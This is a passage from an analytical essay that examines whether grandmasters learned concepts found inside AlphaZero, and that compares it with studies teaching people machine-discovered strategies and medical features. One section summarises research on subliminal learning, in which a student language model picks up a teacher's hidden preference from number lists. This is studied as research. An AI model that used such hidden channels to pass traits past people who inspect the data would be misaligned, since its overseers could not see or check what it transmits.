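Researchers could test this by playing out AlphaZero's line on a board for the player until White has pushed the pawn to a6, then asking who is better. If the player immediately prefers White, their judgement was right and they only needed to calculate further ahead. A player who still prefers Black has not accepted that the space is worth the material.

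### Can familiar ideas make a new concept?

The players explained AlphaZero's moves in ordinary chess terms such as weaknesses, hooks and counterplay. Schut and colleagues argue that there could still be something new to learn, because a concept can be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material, and yet be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. They add that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words carry existing ideas.

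A combination of familiar ideas can be worth teaching. Many chess players learn a standard attack called the Greek gift, in which White sacrifices a bishop on h7 and then brings a knight and the queen towards the exposed king. A beginner may know what a sacrifice is and how to attack with a queen and knight, but still have to learn the Greek gift.

But chess books also explain when the Greek gift works. For instance, Black must not be able to chase away or capture the attacking pieces too easily. A student can use such conditions to tell a good opportunity from a bad one. Nobody has written down equivalent conditions for AlphaZero's concepts, and the researchers acknowledge that the link between their two Phase 1 examples may not be obvious. Without such conditions, it is hard to tell whether a player who says "this provokes a weakness" has grasped a new combination or is using an old idea.

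In the forum discussion of the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader couldn't work out the concept even after seeing the positions, and asked whether something nobody can articulate is really a concept. Another replied that people can act on ideas they can't put into words. A player could have learned a concept without being able to describe it, so vague comments are weak evidence against learning. But they are also weak evidence for it, so any case that the players learned the concept has to rest on something other than their comments.

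### How reliable are people's accounts of their own thinking?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can explain their own judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for their reasons, they give causes that seem plausible.

One of their examples is an experiment by Norman Maier from 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said this hint had helped. Maier also showed some people a useless hint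 before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

A grandmaster might similarly find bishop to b3 because of something in the Phase 2 solutions but attribute the move to experience. Another might credit AlphaZero for a move they would have found anyway. Asking the players whether they had used the concept would therefore not have established whether they had.

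Nisbett and Wilson also propose a stricter test, under which an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read one of several versions of a job applicant's file, which differed in details such as her looks and academic record. They rated the applicant and estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the participants' estimates correlated -0.31 with the real effects. Critics have disputed the experiment's statistics, but the comparison with outsiders is still useful.

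Researchers could make the same comparison in chess by showing AlphaZero's bishop move to grandmasters who took no part in the study and asking why it is good. If these grandmasters also mention the weakened pawn and the hook, the participant's comment shows only that strong players can explain strong moves.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) are more optimistic in *Verbal Reports as Data*, arguing that people can report what they are paying attention to and can often recall it just afterwards. Reports become unreliable when researchers ask about something people never noticed, such as what caused a decision, because people then have to infer the answer. An unprompted mention of an idea is also better evidence than a "yes" to a question about it.

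On this view, "I considered moving the rook to e3" is more trustworthy than "I chose this move because of what I had learned". One strength of the grandmaster study is that the researchers invited any thoughts about the position and did not prompt the players with names for the concepts. But the players worked at home, so the researchers couldn't see whether they wrote while thinking or tidied up their reasons afterwards. This could matter because *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reports that accounts given during a decision generally revealed more about its steps than accounts given later.

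Even a careful record may leave out what brought a move to mind. Ericsson and Simon explain that when people practise a skill enough, they stop being aware of its intermediate steps and can't report them. A world champion may simply see that the bishop belongs on b3, and the notes would then contain only the move and some calculations that support it.

The best evidence in the notes would therefore be reasons players gave in Phase 3, before seeing the solution, that matched ideas from the puzzles they had studied and were rarer in their Phase 1 notes. Schut and colleagues withhold the players' individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't look for such reasons or check whether the quoted comments are typical. The concern is understandable, since the preprint thanks the four participants by name (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) and readers might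 recognise who wrote what. But the researchers could ask independent experts to classify the notes in confidence, then publish only the totals. This wouldn't take much work, as there are only about a hundred answers across the two tests.

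## Did the puzzles carry a single concept to begin with?

A grandmaster can learn a concept from a set of puzzles only if the puzzles share one. Schut and colleagues grouped their puzzles by concept vector, so we need to know how they found these vectors and how easily a position can fit one.

### How to find a concept vector

The method can start from a single position in one of AlphaZero's games. In layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers used, each position gives 16,384 activations. The vector has to weight these so that, as described earlier, the total is higher along AlphaZero's chosen line of play than along the rejected ones. To find the simplest such vector, Schut and colleagues solve this problem:

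minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

where

- v is the concept vector, which gives each activation a weight
- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs
- z⁺ₜ is the activations t moves into the chosen line
- z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the activations t moves into a rejected line that branches off after j moves
- T is the length of the lines, and T̃ is the last point at which a rejected line may branch off.

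Minimising the sum of the weights tends to make most of them zero. Suppose a network had only three activations, and those for the chosen line differed from those for a rejected one by (3, 1, −2) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after two. The vector (½, 0, 0) uses only the first activation and gives totals of 1.5 and 1, so the chosen line scores higher both times.

The printed formula has a simpler solution, a vector of zeros. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, so the inequality holds, and no vector has a smaller sum. The researchers must have ruled this out, for example by requiring the chosen line to score higher by at least 1, but they do not mention such a margin in the preprint. They clearly did not use zero vectors, because when they tested the method on chess ideas from the program Stockfish, the inequalities held for about 76% of new examples in layer 19. A zero vector would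 have satisfied them all.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for another chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. A zero vector also minimises the formula they print, though their results likewise show that they used nonzero vectors. In both cases, probably only the description is incomplete, but anyone repeating the work would have to fill in what is missing.

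### Why a vector almost always exists

A vector that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones is easy to find, because it has far more weights to adjust than inequalities to satisfy. Schut and colleagues used lines of five or ten moves. With ten moves and about six places to branch off, one starting position gives at most about 60 inequalities, while the vector has 16,384 weights.

Each inequality concerns the difference between two sets of activations. If none of these differences is a linear combination of the others, some vector must satisfy every inequality by a positive margin. This condition is easy to meet with 60 differences in thousands of dimensions. Such a vector would also exist if someone swapped the labels and treated AlphaZero's rejected lines as its choices.

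Eight puzzles chosen at random would also almost always fit a single vector, because eight lines of ten moves give only 80 inequalities. So finding one vector that fits all eight of a concept's puzzles does not by itself show that they have anything interesting in common.

The researchers had a harder task, because they fixed the vector first and then looked for new positions that fitted it. But they searched 30,000 positions, and some would fit any vector by chance. If each inequality were a coin toss, an arbitrary vector would satisfy all five inequalities of a five-move line in one position out of 32, or about 940 of the 30,000. With ten-move lines, it would satisfy all ten in one position out of 1,024, or about 29. The real numbers would probably be higher, because consecutive positions in a line are similar and tend to pass or fail together.

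Even a vector with no meaning can supply a set of puzzles. In the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues describe generating a vector from random numbers and using it to find "random prototypes" for comparison. They could have shown that the real vectors were different by reporting how many positions fitted each kind of vector, but they did not.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related point about networks in general. A network that represents two things as distinct features must separate them along some direction, but finding such a direction does not prove that the network represents them that way. Schut and colleagues knew that many of their candidates would be useless, so they filtered them.

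### What the student network learned

The teachability filter is the best evidence that the vectors represented something meaningful. For each candidate, the student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the finished program's probabilities for every move, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions.

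| Student trained on | Concept's other prototypes | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's prototypes | Largest improvement | Improved, but less |
| Random positions | Improved less | Improved less |

The results show that the student didn't just memorise answers. For some concepts, brief training on prototypes brought it to a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

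The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% limit they used to choose the student. Taken literally, their explanation means that most candidates failed because no suitable student existed, perhaps because earlier versions already knew the moves. They do not say how many failed because a student tried to learn the concept and couldn't, so the 97.6% figure does not show that the test of learning was very strict.

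The choice of student also makes the comparison with random positions less fair. The student disagreed with AlphaZero on at least four in five of the concept's prototypes, so most of them could correct a mistake. If it already knew the best move in many of the random positions, it had less to learn from them. The prototypes could then be better teaching material because they were harder, which would also explain why training on them improved the student's play in random positions more than training on random positions did. Researchers could test this by training the student on random positions where it disagreed with AlphaZero just as often.

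As mentioned earlier, a student trained on one concept improved more on concepts linked to it on the researchers' map than on unlinked ones. This is better evidence that the concepts differed from each other. The gap in improvement was still significant after Schut and colleagues subtracted the score of a student trained on random data, to allow for some concepts being easier than others. Training on harder positions would not obviously produce this pattern. However, linked concepts might share some prototypes, and the researchers do not mention removing positions that a student had already seen.

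### Would a person learn what the student learned?

The student had two advantages over the grandmasters. It was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same structure and much of the same training. It also received AlphaZero's probability for every possible move, while the grandmasters saw a few of the best lines.

Research on language models suggests that such advantages can matter a great deal. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers, then train a student model on the lists. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although a person could study the same lists without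 learning anything about cats.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting weights. Training one such model to imitate the other's outputs on any subject can pull its weights towards the other's, and so change its behaviour on other subjects. They found no such effect between models with different starting weights.

AlphaZero's student and teacher came from the same training run, so subliminal learning might also have happened in the teachability filter, though nobody has tested for it in AlphaZero. The student could have improved without subliminal learning, because it trained on good chess moves and was tested on chess moves. But this kind of learning could let a network pass the filter by using information that a person would not notice.

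Newer experiments complicate the explanation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small language models that differed in their starting weights, training data or both. When students trained on lists of numbers and came from the same model as their teacher, 97% ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group. Only 19% did when teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. Among these successful students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points with a shared starting model and by 0.8 points without one.

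Tang and colleagues also ran a version closer to the AlphaZero filter, in which students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Preferences passed between all kinds of teacher-student pairs, and pairs that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage. Much of the effect depended on the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text contained none. When the researchers removed these names from the training objective, the effect became much weaker.

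These results suggest that AlphaZero's shared starting point matters less, and the full list of probabilities matters more. A student could learn from the small probabilities that AlphaZero gives to moves it would never play, but the grandmasters never saw those probabilities.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond the models researchers have tested. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it often depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. But Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model after training all the weights.

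One student's success may also be a poor guide to another's. In one set of experiments, Tang and colleagues found that teachers from very early in training could pass a preference to later students, but later teachers passed almost nothing to early students. AlphaZero's filter could therefore keep concepts that people can't learn and reject some that they can. Schut and colleagues recognise that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching a person.

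A better student for the filter would be a network that started from different weights and learned only AlphaZero's chosen move. DeepMind already had a suitable network, since McGrath and colleagues had examined a second AlphaZero trained from a different random start. If that network also learned a concept from its prototypes, the concept would be less likely to depend on quirks of the original network. This student would still be a network, but its task would be closer to the grandmasters'.

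### New to human games, or new to humans?

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and measured how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, the other layer they used, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544.

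Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. The raw descriptions of the positions covered slightly fewer directions for AlphaZero than for people (728 against 730), which counts against the alternative explanation that AlphaZero's games include a wider variety of positions.

The filter itself gives each concept vector a novelty score, based on how accurately each set of games can rebuild it:

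error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they used. A random vector could be rebuilt about equally well from either set, so it would pass at most about half the time. Of the concepts that reached this filter, 72.9% passed. This is better than chance, but the researchers had found the vectors in AlphaZero's games, so we would expect them to be easier to rebuild from those games.

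The filter measures what is unusual in human games, which may include ideas people already know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because their opponents avoid the positions where it works. Both sets of activations also come from AlphaZero's network, so they show how AlphaZero represents human games, not how the players thought about them.

A vector that combined two unrelated ideas could also pass this filter. If both ideas were rare in human games, the vector would look just as novel as one that represented a single idea.

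### Does AlphaZero use these concepts?

A network's activations can contain information that it never uses to choose a move. To check for this, Schut and colleagues tried adding a concept vector to the activations and seeing whether AlphaZero's moves changed. They replaced the activations z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

where α controls the size of the change, β limits how much of the vector they add, and ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors.

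The test used strategic themes that people had already labelled, such as open files and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Each theme had 100 puzzles with known solutions. Adding a theme's vector could help the network solve more of that theme's puzzles, and vectors that fitted their theme better helped more.

This is good evidence that the method can find directions that affect play, but some of the changes in moves might come from shrinking the activations. The researchers set β to 0.01, so when α is one half, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only one two-hundredth of their original length. They do not report testing this by shrinking the activations without adding anything, or by adding a random vector.

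The larger problem is that "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" reports this test for the labelled themes but not for the concepts taught to the grandmasters. The labelled themes had the advantage that people had already grouped their puzzles, whereas a discovered concept's puzzles are grouped using the concept vector itself. A useful test would be to remove that vector from AlphaZero's activations and see whether the network stops preferring the right moves in the concept's puzzles while still playing well in other positions.

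Even if a vector passed this test, it might not be the only one that could. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For small changes, adding v to a network's activations changes its output by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix describing how sensitive the output is to each activation. If w is a direction that does not affect the output, then Jw = 0 and

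J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

so v and v + w have the same effect. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever some directions have no effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of finding vectors for traits such as formality and politeness in two language models. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, yet adding either one gave similar scores for the trait. The similar scores would be less surprising if neither vector had much effect. AlphaZero's concept vectors are less arbitrary, because the method for finding them always minimizes the sum of weights. This narrows the range of possible vectors, but it does not show that AlphaZero itself divides chess into those concepts.

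### Would another method find the same concepts?

If a concept is a unit in the network, different methods of finding it should give the same result. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent another network's activations as combinations of a few directions, called features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, using the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

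A larger experiment is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. The features that reappeared almost every time contributed the most to describing the activations and predicting the next word. Those that almost never reappeared contributed much less, and though they differed individually between autoencoders, together they covered similar regions of the activations each time.

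AlphaZero's concepts could be like either kind of feature. The method for finding them involves choices that could have a similar effect to random starting weights, which it doesn't use. For example, the researchers had to choose how long the lines should be, which rejected lines to use, and whether to include both players' positions. Getting the same puzzles from slightly different choices would be good evidence for a stable concept. If the vectors changed but stayed within the same small region, it might make more sense to teach the region as a group of related ideas.

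Many methods have this problem. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that existing approaches often fail to recover one standard set of features, and calls for methods that guarantee a unique answer. Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word can refer to a single neuron, a direction, part of an autoencoder's description or part of a larger circuit.

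### Do human ideas fade inside chess networks?

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts near the network's output, where they expected more complex ones. If human concepts become harder to detect there, a new vector might represent something hard to describe in human vocabulary.

Lomasov and colleagues found such a pattern in an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They tested whether its activations could distinguish positions showing each of six human ideas, including control of the centre. In early layers, their best methods were about 80% to 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. They describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien".

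This would fit with machines having unique knowledge, but there are more ordinary explanations. Once a network has nearly selected its move, tracking who controls the centre may no longer be useful. Or the network may still contain that information in a form that a simple test can't detect.

In AlphaZero itself, however, McGrath and colleagues found that many human ideas became easier to detect up to about the tenth layer and then stayed that way, although a few faded. In tests by Schut and colleagues, vectors for human strategic themes satisfied the inequalities for 92% of new examples in layer 19 and 90% in layer 23. AlphaZero's later layers therefore still contain a lot of information about human ideas, and a vector from these layers could easily be a mixture of them.

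Lomasov and colleagues also tested vectors found in ordinary chess on Chess960, a version that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that players can't rely on memorised openings. The vectors were less accurate there. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the network had memorised patterns. But vectors found using only Chess960 positions scored almost the same, 72.5%, so the new positions may have been harder to classify, or 40 examples of each idea may have been too few. Testing AlphaZero's concept vectors on Chess960 would still be a good way to find out whether they depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

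### What do the puzzles have in common?

Schut and colleagues concede that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what unites the bishop and queen puzzles from Phase 1, or what makes these uses of known chess principles a distinct concept for AlphaZero.

The paper's map of concepts is meant to clarify this. The concept behind these puzzles has a positive link to White's space, meaning control over more of the board. It also has a negative link in the other direction, and the paper suggests this is because space is easier to gain when you have little of it. Both explanations are plausible, but if positive and negative links can each support the same interpretation, the links are weak evidence for it.

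The map also contains 29% of all possible links between its 791 concepts, so a link to space is not very distinctive. Before drawing the map, the researchers removed 580 other concepts because their scores were almost perfectly correlated with those of concepts they kept. Many of the removed concepts may have been human ones, since the set included several versions of the same Stockfish measures. But with so many removed, some of the discovered concepts may also have been near-copies of each other.

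A single puzzle can also fit several vectors, so some of the grandmasters saw the same puzzles while studying different concepts. A good chess move often serves several purposes, so this overlap is not a mistake. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve more than one concept, though they search for one at a time. A player studying such a puzzle cannot tell which purpose to learn from it.

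Strong players who took no part in the study could help settle whether people can see what the puzzles share. Researchers could give them the eight puzzles for each of two concepts, with AlphaZero's solutions, and ask them to sort the sixteen into two groups. If their groups matched the concepts better than chance, the puzzles would share something a grandmaster could see and learn. If not, the concept could still exist in AlphaZero, but it would be harder to believe that the study's players had worked it out in an hour from a mixture of unlabelled puzzles.

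### What can a better score show about the vector?

Suppose the researchers had repeated the study with puzzles chosen using a random vector and the same checks for difficulty and quality. The players might still have improved by learning AlphaZero's general style, but nobody would conclude that they had learned the concept represented by the random vector.

The grandmasters' scores therefore can't show that their puzzles carried a single concept. At most, they show that studying some of AlphaZero's solutions helped the grandmasters find others. To attribute any of the improvement to the vector, researchers would need to find that players improved more when both the studied puzzles and the test puzzles were selected with it than when both were selected with a random vector.

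Such a result would show that the vector groups positions in a way people can use, but not that AlphaZero groups them the same way, because many other vectors would fit the same eight puzzles. The difference may not matter to a chess coach, who can use good exercises wherever they come from. But showing that the players learned a concept AlphaZero uses would also require evidence from the network, such as a change in its moves when the vector is removed.

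A failure to improve is equally hard to interpret. On two of the thirteen concepts, the players did worse after studying. The vectors for those two concepts may have been meaningless, or they may have represented real ideas that four examples were too few to teach.

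## What have other attempts to teach people machine knowledge shown?

The grandmaster study is hard to interpret partly because nobody can say exactly what its concepts are. Other researchers have taught people machine-discovered strategies and visual features that can each be described in a sentence, which makes it easier to check what people learned.

Little of this work involves chess. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge of game-playing programs to teach people, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grandmaster study. Some newer chess experiments measure how people perform while they are being helped, not whether they learn. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), researchers intervened while 20 players from local clubs were playing. In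 *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), people solved puzzles while a written strategy stayed on the screen. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) tested people after a practice session and gave a control group placebo explanations, but it taught forks and pins, which beginners can already learn from chess books.

### A strategy that people rarely find alone

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supplying the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked. Its 1,155 participants were ordinary people from Britain and the United States who played a simple online game.

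In each round, a player makes ten moves through a network of 12 points. The links between points are worth anything from −50 to 400 points, and the player sees only the links that lead out of the current point. The obvious approach is to take the best link on offer, which earns at most ten times 200, or 2,000 points. But the 400-point links lie beyond at least three links that cost 50 points each. A player who accepts those losses first can earn up to

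7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

A small neural network learned this strategy by trial and error in about five minutes, over 20,000 practice rounds. Of the 600 people who played in groups without machines, only one discovered it, and four others then learned it.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. They could see the candidates' average scores, but not which ones were machines. The learner watched the chosen player solve a network, copied the solution, and then tried the same network alone. After doing this with four networks, the learner solved four new ones without help, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

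People who could learn directly from the machines scored about 405 points more, on average, than people at the same stage in the all-human populations. In the last generation, which had no direct contact with machines, the difference was still 229 points (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). People in nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines still used the strategy in that generation, compared with one of the 15 all-human populations. Fisher's exact test, with each population counted as a single result, gives a p-value of about 0.005.

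This is much better evidence than the grandmasters' scores. The all-human populations were an active control, since their members also watched, copied and practised. A general gain from those activities would have appeared in both kinds of population. The scores also don't depend on agreeing with the machine, because a good route earns the same points whether it came from a person or the machine.

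In each later generation of the populations with machines, about 30% to 50% of participants could also explain their strategy, writing that they deliberately accepted losses. The researchers didn't pass these explanations on, so people had to work out the idea from the moves alone, as the grandmasters did.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe this as people internalising the discovery, but their experiment can't distinguish functional acquisition from a narrow heuristic such as "take the losses first". Before the experiment, they compared two simple rules on every network, one that always takes the highest immediate reward and one that takes a 50-point loss whenever possible. They discarded the roughly 9% of networks where taking the highest immediate reward did better. This made the game fairer to learners, but it also removed the cases that would have shown whether people knew when not to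 take the loss. The results support the claim that people learned at least a narrow heuristic that works on new networks of the same kind.

### Teaching people how to plan

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, tested people in a situation where the strategy they had learned was no longer especially useful. The machine knowledge here was a strategy that the researchers had computed mathematically rather than found inside a neural network.

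In their main game, a player guides a spider along a three-step path through a web. Each location holds a gain or a loss, which stays hidden until the player clicks on it and pays $1. The stakes rise from at most $4 at the first step to $48 at the last. The best strategy is therefore to check the endpoints first, then stop looking and move as soon as one shows $48.

Players had to click to get information, so the researchers could see how they planned as well as where they moved. An automated tutor responded to every click. After a poor click, it made the player wait and highlighted the locations the player should have checked. One control group received similar feedback, but only about where they moved. Another practised without feedback.

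The table shows average scores from four experiments, each with different participants. Zero is the score for choosing a path at random, and 100 is the score of the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test after training | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game about flights | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight game a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
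| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The first three rows are strong evidence against a general gain, since practice and ordinary feedback helped much less than the tutor. The clicks also show what people learned. On the same game, those who had worked with the tutor began by checking an endpoint in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with about 65% in the other groups. In a statistical analysis, this change accounted for the whole benefit.

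The road trip was a much less familiar task. Participants typed the names of cities into a search engine to find cheap hotels, and had to finish in a city with an airport. Hotel prices varied most in cities with airports, so it made sense to check those first. People who had trained with the tutor did so in 46.3% of rounds, compared with 39.4% in both other practice groups. Their scores were not significantly higher than those of people who had received feedback on their moves. Even this modest transfer came after prompting, because the researchers had asked everyone beforehand how the lesson from the first game might apply to planning a road trip.

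In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the tutor's strategy in a new environment where it was neither especially effective nor ineffective. Callaway and colleagues conclude that people had learned a concrete strategy rather than gained insight into the structure of the environment. They add that people seem to find it hard to recognise where the strategy helps, and that researchers should solve this problem before releasing such tutors to the public. We would expect this result if people had learned a narrow heuristic, but the evidence would be stronger if the strategy had worked worse in the new environment.

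Another experiment shows that scores can rise without people learning the whole strategy. The researchers made the stakes equal at every step, which made the best strategy complicated. Training with the tutor raised the average score to 77.2, compared with 59.0 for practice alone. But the record of clicks showed that the probability of using a strategy similar to the best one rose only from 0.6% to 16.8%. Even if switching to such a strategy raised a player's score from 59 to a perfect 100, those switches would explain only about 7 of the 18 points gained. The rest presumably came from simpler improvements.

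The grandmasters' training was more like the feedback on moves, which helped little here. The grandmasters saw which lines AlphaZero preferred, but not how it had narrowed down the possibilities. The comparison is limited because a grandmaster can spend five minutes working out why a move is good, while these participants were playing short rounds of an unfamiliar game. Still, the comparison suggests that a machine's answers may not teach people well when the useful knowledge is how to search for them.

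### A warning sign in colon cancer

Medicine offers a test that the chess study didn't have, because doctors can compare a machine's idea with what later happened to patients.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues built a model that uses microscope images of a patient's tumour to estimate their risk of dying from colorectal cancer. Features that doctors already record, such as how far the cancer has spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores. To find out what else affected the scores, the researchers sorted small patches of the images into 200 groups, using a different network that had been trained to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike. Together, these groups explained 73% to 80% of the variation.

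Patches from one group had by far the highest average risk score. They showed small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers called this the tumour-adipose feature.

Five people then learned to recognise it. They studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and judged 200 new ones. Half of the new patches belonged to the group, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three non-pathologists scored between 90.0% and 95.5%.

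This is close to the prediction test that Kim and colleagues proposed for machine concepts. Unlike in the grandmasters' puzzles, the right answer was "no" for half of the patches. But the researchers drew those patches at random from the rest of the tumour images, so many of them may have looked nothing like the feature. A rule such as "say yes if there is a lot of fat near the tumour" might have worked well. All five learners were also co-authors of the paper, and the researchers did not test them before training to see how well they could do from general knowledge.

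The answers counted as correct if they agreed with the sorting algorithm, so high accuracy doesn't show that the feature matters to patients. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does. Two pathologists studied examples of the feature, then used an ordinary microscope to look for it in slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing which patients had died.

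Before discussing their disagreements, the two raters agreed exactly on a four-level scale in 72% of cases. They agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a respectable 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Published values on standard slides are between 0.23 and 0.28 for another warning sign that pathologists already use, cancer cells invading small vessels.

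The ratings also predicted survival. After adjusting for the stage of the cancer, patients in whom the feature appeared in several places or was widespread had a death rate 1.55 times that of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.25. The increase came from the 63 patients in whom it was widespread. Patients with the feature in only one or a few places survived about as well as those without it. For deaths from the cancer itself, the main comparison also showed a higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 36 such deaths.

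The earlier paper shows that people can agree with the machine's labels, and the later one shows that people's judgements of the feature predict survival. L’Imperio and colleagues do not report comparing their pathologists' ratings with the algorithm's ratings of the same slides, so the pathologists may have been using either the machine's feature or a similar one of their own that also predicts survival. Which one they used makes no difference to a patient, but it matters if we want to know whether a concept passed from the machine to the doctors.

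Pathologists could have had such an idea without the machine, because other pathologists did. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the machine's feature with one that pathologists had described independently, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no other tissue between them, and reports "striking similarities". A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, also describes substantial overlap, though all the studies it covers were retrospective. The overlap makes it more likely that the feature is biologically real, and less likely that only a machine could have found it.

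Together, the pathology studies are good evidence that people can learn to use a feature that a machine has pointed out. They come closer to showing functional acquisition than the grandmaster study does, but they don't include difficult near misses. They offer no support for representational acquisition, because even someone who learned the feature perfectly would be grouping images as the similarity network does, and a different network predicts survival.

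### Seeing a patient's sex in the retina

In one case, the learners were eye doctors who clearly started without the knowledge. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* was right about 87% of the time on photographs from the same source as its training data and 79% on photographs from an outside hospital. Its developers noted that clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas.

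In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues set out to use a neural network to find retinal differences between men and women, and then to teach those differences to 26 ophthalmologists. According to the study's abstract, as reproduced in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (2023), the ophthalmologists did no better before training than chance or 31 non-experts. After training, their performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

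A large effect of this kind doesn't have to mean high accuracy. If almost everyone starts near 50%, the standard deviation is small. If it were five percentage points, for example, the same effect would raise the average from 50% to only about 63%.

Still, the result is hard to explain as a general gain, because getting used to the test wouldn't tell a doctor which eyes belong to women. The doctors must have learned to use some real difference between women's and men's eyes, since the right answer was the patient's sex, not the network's prediction.

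It is less clear that the doctors learned the features the network uses. They studied features that researchers had identified with the network's help, and the network may also rely on others. A later paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind AI's predictions of sex as elusive. A doctor who uses one genuine cue out of many has learned something useful, but perhaps only a small part of what the network uses.

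### What changed in Go after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for years, far longer than the few hours the grandmasters spent with AlphaZero's solutions. Go is therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether people can absorb machine concepts through long exposure.

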